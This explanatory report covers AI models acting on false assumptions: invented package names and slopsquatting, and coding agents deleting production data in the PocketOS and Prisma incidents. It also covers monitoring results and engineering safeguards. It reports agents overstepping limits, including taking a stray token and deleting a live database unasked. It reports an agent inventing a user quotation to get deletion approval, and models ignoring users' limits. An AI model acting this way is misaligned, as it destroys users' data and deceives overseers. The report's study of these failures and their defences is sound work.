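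Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested how 17 open-weight models handle such requests. Their 270 impossible requests included invented package names, misspelled ones and algorithms that mathematics rules out. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. A response counted as a failure if it contained code for the impossible request, even with a warning that the package might not exist.

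| Kind of name in the request | Models wrote code for it |
|---|---|
| Invented npm package | 94% |
| Invented Rust package | 87% |
| Invented C header file | 76% |
| Invented Go module | 63% |
| Invented PyPI module | 63% |
| Invented Java interface | 33% |
| Misspelled name of a real package | 14% |

One request was for help with dotenv-vault-lite, an npm package that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip, and 16 of the 17 models treated the package as real. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest failure rate overall, described the fictional @secure-io/sanitize as a lightweight library from Microsoft. The false attribution makes the error worse because it gives the programmer a reason not to check.

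A misspelled name, like "reprot_final.docx" in the earlier example, is easier to resolve than an invented one because it usually has one obvious match. If a user misspells "requests", a popular Python package, a model can correct it. An invented name like dotenv-vault-lite contains no misspelling to notice, and it follows the pattern of thousands of real npm names, so a model is likely to treat it as real. But misspellings aren't always harmless. Twist and colleagues (2025), cited by Dasu and colleagues, found that they can lead models to invent imports.

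Larger models helped much less with names than with mathematics. The failure rate on impossible algorithms and contradictory requirements fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest, but on invented npm and Rust packages it fell only from 100% to 85%. A model can work out from general principles that an algorithm is impossible, but whether someone has published a package under a particular name is an arbitrary fact that can change after training ends.

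The models wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 requests they could fulfill, so general caution wasn't the obstacle. Wording did affect how they handled the impossible requests. Across all of these, models failed 64% of the time when the request asked for an example for internal documentation and 43% when it came from someone learning the language. The routine documentation wording may suggest that somebody has already approved the package.

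The 94% figure comes from only 12 npm requests, each tried once on every model, and the study included no closed models such as GPT or Claude. The figure measures how often models accept a false name that someone gives them, not how often ordinary programming help contains one.

### Names that models invent themselves

Models also recommend nonexistent packages when the user hasn't named a package. Spracklen and colleagues measured this in a 2024 study, *We Have a Package for You!*, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

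Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their answers contained at least one invented package. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer worse than the others. But the best of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5, only did about as well as the best model of 2024, so the leading commercial models have barely improved by this measure. The questions may also have been in the newer models' training data, which would make the rates misleadingly low.

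Small models that run on a programmer's own computer can invent packages much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39.2% of its packages. A version with 6.7 billion parameters invented 12.6% in Python but 44.8% in Rust. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that the rate also depends on the request. Local coding models invented packages at rates of 0% to 10% in routine work and 40% to 73% when the prompts were designed to provoke this.

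Asking a second model isn't a dependable check here either. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, and 54 of them differed from the name of a real package by a single character. Models evidently produce misspellings of their own, although the models in Dasu and colleagues' test usually caught misspellings by users.

### When someone registers the name

An invented package name usually does little damage, because the installation fails with an error. But an attacker can ask popular models ordinary programming questions, collect the names they invent and publish malicious packages under those names. When a model later recommends one of them, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation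 coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack.

The attack is cheap. Churilov notes that anyone with an email address can publish on npm or PyPI and that neither registry reviews first uploads. He estimates that collecting invented names at the scale of his study would cost about $1,160. A name that several models invent is especially useful to an attacker because one registration can reach the users of several companies' products.

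The evidence so far suggests that people do register package names that models invent, but fairly rarely. Of 2,282 names that didn't exist when the models invented them, people registered 25 within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, and two were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the other 22, some of which may be ordinary projects or registrations by researchers trying to protect users. He also found that models still recommend at least 23 names that hosted malware before the registries removed it.

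The risk is greater when an agent installs packages by itself, because a programmer might look at the package's page first and notice that it appeared last week and has no documentation. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that when an agent installs a malicious package, the attacker's code can run in the agent's environment and may be able to steal data or reach other systems.

### Checking the registry and an approved list

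The simplest defence is to look up each name in the registry before installing anything. If the registry has no such package, software can stop the installation and tell the model why. This works equally well for names the user got wrong and names the model invented.

The lookup has to use the package's name, which can differ from the name a program imports. A Python program may contain the line "import cv2", for example, but the package that provides cv2 is called opencv-python. A check that searched PyPI for every imported name could reject correct code. Churilov made this mistake in earlier versions of his study. Correcting it removed between 144 and 207 names per model from the count of invented packages, and 26 from the list that all five models shared. But if the model writes an installation command, the check should use the exact name in that command, because the computer will fetch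 the package with that name.

Checking that a package exists is also a weak test of whether it is the right one. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended installing pywfm to read oscilloscope files, but the PyPI package with that name is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. Pywfm would pass a registry check, as would the 25 invented names that people later registered. Thirteen of the names with a history of malware would also pass, because npm has replaced the malware with placeholder packages.

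Raj and Sahu therefore add a second check for names that exist. A classifier uses ten features of the package's name and PyPI record to estimate whether the package is suspicious. Over 300 prompts, their whole system produced code free of invented packages in 76% of runs. This figure describes the final code, so it doesn't measure how many malicious packages the classifier would catch.

A company can go further and let its agents install only packages from an approved list. An attacker who registers an invented name then gains nothing unless someone at the company approves it. The list also blocks pywfm if nobody there has a use for it. However, a programmer who needs a new package has to wait for a review. The review has to establish what the package is and who publishes it, because the list offers no protection if reviewers approve whatever the model suggests.

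Neither check can detect a false claim about real code. In 18% of the failures involving invented packages and features, Dasu and colleagues found that the code used only real components and the model had attached the fictional name to it. Such a program installs and runs, but the programmer may believe it uses a security library that doesn't exist.

When a name fails the check, software shouldn't silently replace it with the nearest real one. That would usually work for a misspelling of "requests", but the nearest match for dotenv-vault-lite might be a real package with different features, and the user would never learn that the one she asked for doesn't exist. It is safer to report that the name has no match and offer the similar package as a suggestion.

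## Coding agents that deleted data after assuming what a target was

An attempt to install a nonexistent package usually produces an error message, but a request to delete the wrong database produces none, because the database and its identifier are real. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking.

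Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, set to run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's databases ran on Railway, a software hosting service. PocketOS had two environments, or separate running copies of its system: production for customers and staging for testing changes.

### The deletion and the recovery

Crane posted the fullest first-hand account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X on 25 April. The day before, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch, which generally means that one program presents a password or key that another doesn't accept. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage area that holds a database's files.

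Deleting a volume is sometimes a reasonable fix. Some databases set their password only when they first create their files, so a programmer who changes a test database's password may delete its volume and let the database start again. If the model's training data contained a lot of advice to do this, its prior would have made deletion more likely. This is only a possible reason, because Crane doesn't explain what the mismatch was.

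To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and he didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

The agent then sent Railway one request containing the token, the command volumeDelete and a volume identifier beginning with 3d2c42fb. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds.

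Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest other backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, but on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By 27 April it had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's post announcing the recovery.

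### Where the reports conflict

Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) describes the original task differently, saying that the agent was optimising the company's infrastructure and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". The difference matters because a user who asks for a clean-up has asked for something to be removed. Business Today attributes this account to Crane, but his post contains no such command. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, agrees with Crane that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Their version is more credible because Crane's company and Railway both had access to first-hand information, and Railway had no obvious reason to make its customer look better.

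Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS got back. According to Techzine, PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from the past few months. That was true when Crane wrote his first post, but Abdelwahab reports that the customer is running again with all its data, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete.

The three-month-old backup was the newest one Crane could reach, but Railway had newer data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, where customers manage their systems. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and he doesn't specify whether the recovery used those or the ordinary backups. The difference matters to other customers because Crane accuses Railway of storing ordinary backups in the same volume as the data, and he quotes its documentation as saying that wiping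 a volume deletes them all.

The reported recovery time of 30 minutes leaves out a wait of more than a day. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper counts the 30 minutes from when he and Crane connected. But Crane quotes an earlier reply from Cooper on X in his original post, so Cooper must have known something about the incident well before the recovery.

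### What the identifier covered

The identifier 3d2c42fb referred to exactly one volume, but the agent hadn't established which environments that volume belonged to.

Railway distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which its *Manage Volumes with the Public API* defines as a "volume in a specific environment". One volume can have several instances. The command that creates volumes has an option to place instances in all environments at once, according to Railway's description, which mattijsdp quotes in *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*. The deletion request in Crane's post named a volume but no environment.

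The table shows what the identifier could have covered and what two kinds of lookup would have revealed.

| Where the volume had instances | List of volumes in staging | List of every instance of this volume | Data lost by deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging only | Includes it | Staging | Staging |
| Staging and production | Includes it | Staging, production | Both |
| Production only | Doesn't include it | Production | Production |

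Only a complete list of a volume's instances always shows which environments it is in. If the volume was in both staging and production, a list for staging alone would have seemed to confirm that it was safe to delete. This could happen with Railway's command-line tool, because the command "railway volume list" seems to cover one environment at a time. In the output that a user posted in *Phantom volume visible in CLI but not in dashboard*, it prints the word "production" once, above the volumes. An agent that ran the command for staging would have had to run it again for production.

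Abdelwahab describes the target as a production volume, which rules out the first row. Neither he nor Crane says whether the volume also had an instance in staging. If it did, the agent may have found the right volume but misjudged how far the deletion would reach. If not, the agent probably had the wrong volume.

Railway's own software sometimes needs more than the identifier. 0xsikipon reports in *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes* that Railway rejects requests to rename a volume with a token limited to one project, because the request includes the volume's identifier but not the environment, which Railway needs to check the token's permissions.

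The dashboard's design seems to avoid the ambiguity. In another post, Abdelwahab shows a simplified version of Railway's code for delayed deletion, which takes the identifier of a volume instance. Each volume instance belongs to a single environment.

A lookup would have taken very little time. Suppose it took six seconds and a mistake took up 30 hours of one person's time. By the earlier formula, the agent should have skipped the lookup only if it was more than 99.994% sure that the volume belonged to staging alone. Even that calculation is too lenient, because it assumes the user wanted the deletion. The agent should have asked before deleting the volume even if it had been in staging only.

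### The agent's written confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed that "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only", without checking whether environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It also listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as the agent's admission "on the record". Business Today found it surprising that the agent "did not hallucinate" and instead analysed its own failures in detail.

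The reply could be accurate, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A model has no separate record of its reasons, and it generates an explanation as it does any other text, by continuing what is in its context. By then, the context presumably contained the rules, the deletion request, the news that production was gone and a demand for an explanation. An apology that matches each rule to a breach is a likely continuation of that context, regardless of why the model sent the request.

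One way to test a confession is to give the same transcript to a model that took no part in the work and prompt it to explain why it deleted the volume. If that model gives the same account of guessing, the original confession contains only what a reader could have inferred from the transcript. The questionnaire by Song and colleagues showed that models' general descriptions of their own behaviour are unreliable too.

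The session's log should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, listed the volume's instances or was asked to delete anything, so those parts of its reply are easy to check. The log can't directly confirm that the agent believed the deletion would affect only staging. Any reasoning the agent wrote before sending the deletion request would be much better evidence of that belief than its later reply, but Crane's post includes only the request and the reply.

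The main evidence that the agent took the volume for a staging volume, the best-known detail of the incident, is what the agent wrote afterwards. The agent was working in staging at the time, which supports this account. But it might not have considered which environment the volume belonged to, or it might have copied the wrong identifier, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it submitted the wrong bibliography. Looking up the identifier's instances before the deletion would have exposed any of these mistakes.

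### The dispute over responsibility

Crane blames the incident on Cursor, Railway and the way Railway stores backups. He leaves the model's role for a later post, but stresses that he was using the most capable and expensive model available, with explicit safety rules in his project. He argues that customers therefore can't fairly be told to buy a better model.

Crane accuses Cursor of advertising protection that didn't work. He quotes its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. He also cites an earlier failure in December 2025, when an agent deleted files after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team then acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that should restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan.

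The rules the agent quoted are less clear-cut than Crane suggests. One forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, so it didn't literally break this rule. But a sensible programmer would have understood that a ban on rewriting the code's history implies a ban on deleting the database.

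The agent also quoted an emphatic rule against guessing. Such a rule helps only if the model detects that it is guessing. Crane similarly concludes that prompt instructions are advisory and that other software has to enforce the limits.

Neither Cursor nor Anthropic seems to have answered him publicly in the days after the incident. Leib asked both for comment, but his article of 30 April includes no reply, and Tom's Hardware had also seen no statement from either company. This account therefore lacks their side, including any technical reason why Cursor's guardrails didn't stop the request.

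Cooper responded for Railway, telling ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had called an old part of Railway's interface that lacked delayed deletion. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's programming interface had always carried out any authenticated request because customers' automated scripts rely on it to do so. Someone who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. Abdelwahab also concedes that the interface can treat production and staging the same, even though a person knows they are different.

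At least some Railway staff knew about this difference before the agent's deletion. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days earlier. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that volumeDelete is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee added that the documentation already included a warning. Cooper's first reaction to Crane, that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", suggests that he didn't know how his company's interface worked.

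Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives the PocketOS incident as the reason. Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Unlike a confirmation, a delay lets existing scripts keep sending the same requests, but it only helps if somebody notices the mistake within 48 hours. Crane noticed within minutes, so a delay would have saved his data.

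A delay before deletion can also mislead whoever made the request. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes running the same deletion repeatedly because the volume still appeared in Railway's lists. The deletion requests had worked, but the 48-hour delay had not yet ended.

#### The token

Crane and Railway disagree most directly about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane claims that every token is effectively all-powerful because it can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already choose tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment. Crane's token covered his whole account, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious.

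Railway seems to be right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have helped. Crane wanted a token for managing web domains, presumably including those his customers used. A token limited to the production environment would have let him do that, but it would probably also have let the agent delete the production volume, since 0xsikipon reports that project tokens can delete volumes. Crane needed a token that could only change domains, but the only fine-grained permissions Abdelwahab lists are for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

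Crane has some responsibility as well. One reply in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, suggests that customers will be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file "like this guy did". Crane says he would never have stored the token there if he had known what it could do. He had assumed that a token created for domains worked only on domains. This is much like the assumption the agent later described, except that Crane wasn't about to delete anything when he made it.

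Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer tool server, which requires no token on disk and lets the user choose which projects an agent can access. He overstates its safety when he claims that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. An agent can still use a predefined deletion tool on the wrong target, as in the tests by Babu and Indukuri, unless the tool checks the target.

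The data was lost because the agent deleted it without being asked, had access to a powerful token, and used an interface that acted immediately. Removing any one of these factors would have prevented the loss. Crane told Leib that he remains "extremely bullish" on AI but had thought he was protected. He also said that existing tools assume a person is involved.

### A production database in the wrong setting

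In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the production database of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault") (Antipov, 2026) recounts the case from that post, and no independent investigation has confirmed it.

The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages. He had connected the agent directly to the production database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure consistent with a program's code. Prisma stores each change to the structure in a file called a migration, and it can recreate the structure in an empty database by running the migrations in order.

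The agent deleted the data by running "prisma migrate diff", which compares two versions of a database's structure. The command can use a shadow database, a temporary one that Prisma empties and rebuilds from the migrations. The agent set the shadow database's address to that of the production database, so Prisma emptied the production database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations.

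This reset all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and its users, reviews and likes. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared completely because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer recovered most of the information from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild the site and re-enter some of the data.

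Antipov describes this in the headline as Claude confusing production with a test database, and that may be what happened. The agent may instead have correctly identified the address as production but missed that Prisma empties any database it receives as the shadow. That would be a misunderstanding of the term "shadow", which is closer to the case of the contract whose definition of "Trademarks" was missing. It isn't clear from the published account which mistake the agent made.

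The agent should have checked the address if it mistook production for a test database, or read Prisma's documentation if it misunderstood the setting. In either case, software could have prevented the loss by comparing the shadow address with the production address and refusing to run the command if they matched. A filter that looked only for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have missed the command, whose name, "diff", suggests that it only reads data.

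The developer had given the agent access to production and permission to change the database, so unlike the PocketOS agent, it didn't need to find a stray token. After the reset, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer what it had done. It apparently did stop, although Abdelwahab argues that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and may make things worse. As in the PocketOS case, the agent's admission of fault doesn't establish why it ran the command.

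In an older case, from July 2025, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI tried to move a user's files to a folder that didn't exist. On many systems, a command to move a file to a missing folder instead renames the file to the folder's intended name. When several files are moved this way in turn, each can overwrite the last. Checking that the folder existed before moving the first file would have detected the problem.

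### What developers measure

Incident reports like these can't establish a failure rate because they don't count the times agents did similar work without harm, such as when an agent correctly inferred which database a user meant. Crane lists several other losses involving Cursor, including a user's dissertation. The same list could come from a product that destroys data in one session in a thousand or one in a hundred million, depending on how many people use it. The list also leaves out people who lost data and never posted about it.

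Developers have begun to test for accidental deletion before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published the day before the PocketOS incident, describes a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destroying data by accident. GPT-5.5 did better on it than earlier versions.

OpenAI pays particular attention to clean-up tasks in folders where users or other agents are still working. Suppose a user and an agent have both edited files in a folder over the past hour, and the user tells the agent to "undo your changes." The phrase refers only to the agent's edits, but restoring the whole folder to its earlier state would erase the user's edits too. OpenAI trained its agents to undo their own work after long sessions while protecting simulated user work. It reports that GPT-5.5 was significantly better at this than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

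A different test in the same system card had a less reassuring result. OpenAI took recent sessions in which its own staff had used coding agents, stopped each one partway through and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking produce the next step. Software simulated the results of many tool calls so the models couldn't damage real systems. When asked to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones, GPT-5.4 Thinking favoured the real session only 52.5% of the time, hardly better than chance.

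An automated monitor then looked for misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, although nearly all of it was minor. The behaviours that became significantly more common included the model treating existing work as its own, ignoring the user's limits on code changes, and acting when the user had only asked a question.

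The two results can both be right. OpenAI's clean-up test measured whether the model could separate its own edits from the user's, which OpenAI had trained it to do. In ordinary sessions, the same problem appears in less familiar forms. A model may learn to protect a user's recent edits during a clean-up and still assume, in the middle of another task, that a half-finished file is its own draft. A record of which files the agent created or changed would show whether the draft was its own, without relying on the model's judgement.

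Both models showed severity 3 behaviour in 0.01% of the steps, and neither reached severity 4. At that rate, a company whose agents took 50,000 such steps a month would see about five severity 3 incidents a month. OpenAI warns against using these figures as a direct measure of safety outside the company, because work elsewhere differs from its own. The rate also covers all kinds of misbehaviour, not only deleted data.

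The monitor may also miss some cases. It caught 97.6% of 21 real sessions that OpenAI had already rated severity 3, but only 69% of 63 borderline ones. Anthropic's rate for Fable 5.1 getting around restrictions is similarly low, but that doesn't mean the two companies' models are equally safe, because the monitors look for different things in different kinds of work.

Neither company's figure measures how likely an agent with a valid token is to delete the wrong volume. A test of that would need several environments, some of which share volumes, and a tempting reason to delete a volume. It would also need cases where the deletion is correct.

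## Checks that keep a wrong guess from doing damage

The table below compares the earlier cases.

| Case | What was missing | Warning in the visible text | Repair, and how well it worked | Could the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image or file that never arrived | The contents | Usually, such as "the attached contract" | Marking each gap helped in AbsenceBench, a related test | Yes, if the reader finds out before relying on the answer |
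| Unfilled template field | A name or other value | Yes if the braces remain, little or none if the field is blank | Strict rendering stops undefined fields by design | Yes, until the letter goes out |
| Contract term | The definition | Often none | Supplying the original definition fixed many errors | Yes, until somebody acts on the answer |
| Required form field | The call's transcript | Yes, "call audio not transcribed" | An escape value worked for GPT-5.5 but for few other models | Yes, if the company can tell which labels are invented |
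| Three people called Alex | Which one the user meant | Only in the search results | The action gate stopped every wrong target but also many right ones | No, once the email has gone |
| Nonexistent package | The package | Usually none | A registry lookup works until somebody registers the name | Yes if the installation fails, perhaps not if it runs malware |
| PocketOS | Which environments the volume belonged to | None in the identifier | Railway extended its 48-hour delay afterwards | Yes, but only after more than a day |

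In most of these cases, ordinary software could have found the missing fact or detected that it was missing. The contract contained its own definitions, and Railway could have listed every environment the volume belonged to. The main exception is the Alex case, because only the user knew which Alex she meant. It therefore makes sense to have software supply the facts it can reach and to save questions for facts that only a person knows.

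A more attentive model would help when the visible text contains a warning and the form lets the model report the gap. It wouldn't help with the clause about Trademarks, which contained no warning.

The evidence for the repairs is uneven too. Controlled tests support supplying definitions, using escape values and gating actions, but the case for strict rendering, attachment checks and delayed deletion rests mainly on how the software works and on a few incidents.

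### Before the model receives the request

By default, Jinja, a template library for Python, prints nothing for a missing variable. A setting called StrictUndefined turns the mismatch between customer_name and customerName into an error:

```python
from jinja2 import Environment, StrictUndefined
template = Environment(undefined=StrictUndefined).from_string("Write a friendly reply to {{ customer_name }}.")
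template.render(customerName="Tomasz")  # UndefinedError: 'customer_name' is undefined
```

The default setting also skips a loop over a missing list and treats a missing variable as false in a condition. Suppose a clinic's template adds a warning only if the variable "allergies" has a value, and a programmer later renames that variable in the database. The warning disappears for every patient, but the rest of the prompt still reads normally. StrictUndefined also raises an error in this case.

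A team with hundreds of old templates may not want missing variables to stop requests in all of them at once, because some records will lack fields that the templates use. Jinja can log missing variables without stopping the request, so the team can count the failures first. Jinja's DebugUndefined setting instead leaves the placeholder and its braces in the text. For an optional field, the template can test whether the variable is defined and print "No notes on file" if it isn't.

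StrictUndefined accepts a variable that exists but contains an empty string, so the program should also check that required values aren't blank.

The interface can record each file the user selects as an attachment, and the program that assembles the final request can record each file it includes. If a file is on the first list but not the second, the software can immediately prompt the user to upload it again, without involving the model.

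This check has to cover the contents as well as the file names. A scanned contract may arrive with its name and 14 pages but no readable text. A rule that flags any document with fewer than 20 words a page would catch it, but would also flag a set of architectural drawings. The program has to repeat the check for every call to the model, because an application may drop a photo from a long conversation even if an earlier call included it.

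If the user forgot to attach the file, both lists are empty, so they match. Some email programs warn the sender when a message contains the word "attached" but has no attachment. An assistant could do the same, though it would raise a false alarm when somebody asks about an attached garage.

Definitions take more preparation. When a company first loads a contract, a program can store the exact wording of each definition along with the contract's name. If retrieval later selects a clause containing "Trademarks", the program adds that contract's definition and then Exhibit A, which the definition refers to. Following every reference could bring in most of the contract, so the program might stop after two steps and note what it left out. It also has to keep each contract's definitions separate, since two contracts can define "Term" differently.

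Besides adding escape values to fixed choices, teams should check their forms for minimum counts before using them. *Padding to k* (2026) found that open-weight models pad their lists when a schema sets a minimum. If a form requires three complaints and the customer made only one, the model has to invent or repeat something to complete it.

The paper also describes an earlier test in which the prompt stated a count two above the true one. The counts reported by four GPT and Claude models moved 82% to 94% of the way to the false figure, while those from Gemini models barely changed. If a document had five errors and the prompt stated seven, the four models would report between 6.6 and 6.9 on average. A team can usually remove the minimum without losing anything.

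### Identifiers that come only from a lookup

A schema check misses most wrong arguments. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited failed tool calls by seven leading models and found that only 2.1% broke the schema. The others had the right form but a wrong value. Models often took the wrong field, or the wrong item in a list, from an earlier tool's output.

An email tool can avoid some of these errors by not accepting addresses from the model. The contact search gives each result a temporary label, such as person_2, and the email tool accepts only those labels. When the tool sends the message, it replaces the label with the stored address, so the model cannot invent or mistype one. The tool can make an exception for a new address after checking that it appears character for character in the user's message.

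The labels guarantee that the recipient exists, but the model can still choose the wrong Alex, because Alex Novak's label is just as valid as Alex Moreno's. The software therefore also has to record how many people matched and pass unclear cases to a check like the action gate. It should also let labels expire, because the record may change between the search and the action.

### A useful "not found"

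Many search tools return an empty list when they find nothing. Suppose a user asks what "Jonh Smith" owes. An empty list of invoices could mean that Smith has paid everything, or that no customer has a name with that spelling. The model might tell the user that he owes nothing. A more informative reply would be:

```json
{
  "status": "customer_not_found",
  "searched_for": "Jonh Smith",
  "similar_names": ["John Smith", "Joan Smith"]
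}
```

*Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (Spaeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between requests for which the agent has no suitable tools and requests for which the tools run but find no matching data. In one of its examples, a user mistypes a year as 2042 and the last tool returns nothing.

Their system suggests a similar question that the agent can answer. It first replaces specific values with placeholders, so "September 2021" becomes "[timespan]", which helps it check whether the tools could answer that type of question. It then fills the placeholders, keeping the user's values where they caused no problem. Elsewhere it uses alternatives that the tool returned or, if there are none, example values from the data.

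On three benchmarks, this method produced more relevant and answerable suggestions than giving the model a fixed set of examples. Spaeh and colleagues conclude that a description of the tools isn't enough for a model to work out which questions the tools can answer. They also advise programmers to have tools return alternative values, which they expect to improve the suggestions greatly.

The model should treat the alternatives as suggestions. It can reasonably report John Smith's balance and mention the difference in spelling, but it should ask before it sends him a refund. The tool should also list only records the user has permission to see, because otherwise anyone could discover customers' names by entering similar ones.

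### A standard way to ask the user

The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines a way for tools to put questions to users. The protocol, known as MCP, connects AI applications to outside tools. The application that the user sees is the client, and the program that provides the tools is the server. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the steps, which for the email to Alex would be:

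1. The client calls the server's email tool with "Alex" as the recipient.
2. The server finds three matches and returns a result marked "input_required", with a question for the user.
3. The client shows the question to the user.
4. The client repeats the original call and adds the user's answer.
5. The server sends the email.

Before the July 2026 version, the server instead opened its own request to the client while still handling the first one, as Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains. Under the new method, the server doesn't have to store anything while it waits, because it can put the details it needs into a token that the client sends back unchanged.

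The question takes the form of a small schema:

```json
{
  "mode": "form",
  "message": "Three contacts match Alex. Who should get the launch email?",
  "requestedSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "recipient": {
        "type": "string",
        "oneOf": [
          {"const": "contact_104", "title": "Alex Chen, customer service"},
          {"const": "contact_221", "title": "Alex Moreno, launch team"},
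          {"const": "contact_387", "title": "Alex Novak, finance"}
        ]
      }
    },
    "required": ["recipient"]
  }
}
```

The user sees the names and the server receives the matching identifier, so the model doesn't need to copy anything. The same method can get the user's approval without relying on the model's account of it. Fable 5.1 invented a quotation to get permission for a deletion. A server that waited for an answer from the client's form would not have accepted that quotation. But the client has to show the form to a person, and the protocol leaves the interface design open.

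The user can accept, decline or cancel. A cancellation can mean that the user closed the window or that the browser failed to load, so the server shouldn't treat it as permission to pick the most likely Alex. Forms can also include default values, which clients should fill in beforehand if they support them. A default saves a click when the choice hardly matters. For a confidential email, leaving the default out is safer, because the user might submit the form without looking.

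A server may ask questions only if the client has declared that it supports them. An agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask. In that case, the tool should return the list of candidates and stop. Forms must not request passwords or payment details. The server instead links to a secure web page where the user enters them, so an agent that needs a missing password doesn't have to guess it.

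Approvals need protection against reuse. The approval token passes through the client, so the server has to assume an attacker may have altered it. The Model Context Protocol recommends tying the token to the user, the details of the original request and a short time limit. An approval to delete one file then won't work for another. The same approval could still work twice for the same request, so a server that must accept each approval only once has to record the ones it has used.

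The Agent Client Protocol bases its elicitation on MCP's. Neither standard can detect an ambiguous name by itself. If the model has already chosen Alex Novak's address, the server receives a valid call, and nothing in it triggers a question to the user. Elicitation works best with tools that accept the user's own words and do the search themselves.

### Detecting doubtful arguments inside the model

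Yu and colleagues also tried to predict from a model's activations whether an argument would be correct. They recorded the activations just before the model wrote each value, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate correct values from incorrect ones. The probe worked best on activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. On data like its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the probability the model gave to its own tokens.

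Using the probe to choose among several sampled calls raised the share of completely correct calls by 4.2 percentage points on average in models without further training. Using it to select training examples raised the average across five models and seven datasets to 59.6%, compared with 51.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The probe wasn't tested as a signal to stop and ask the user, although that would be an obvious use.

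Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.986 can raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 values a day are wrong, and the probe flags 93% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones, which is roughly what that AUROC allows. It would catch 28 errors and flag about 500 correct values, so only about one alert in 19 would be a real error. That many false alarms would be acceptable if each alert triggered an automatic lookup, but probably not if each one interrupted a user.

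Yu and colleagues report that the probe works less well with a different dataset, model or sampling temperature, so each new setting needs its own labelled examples. It also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models don't normally provide.

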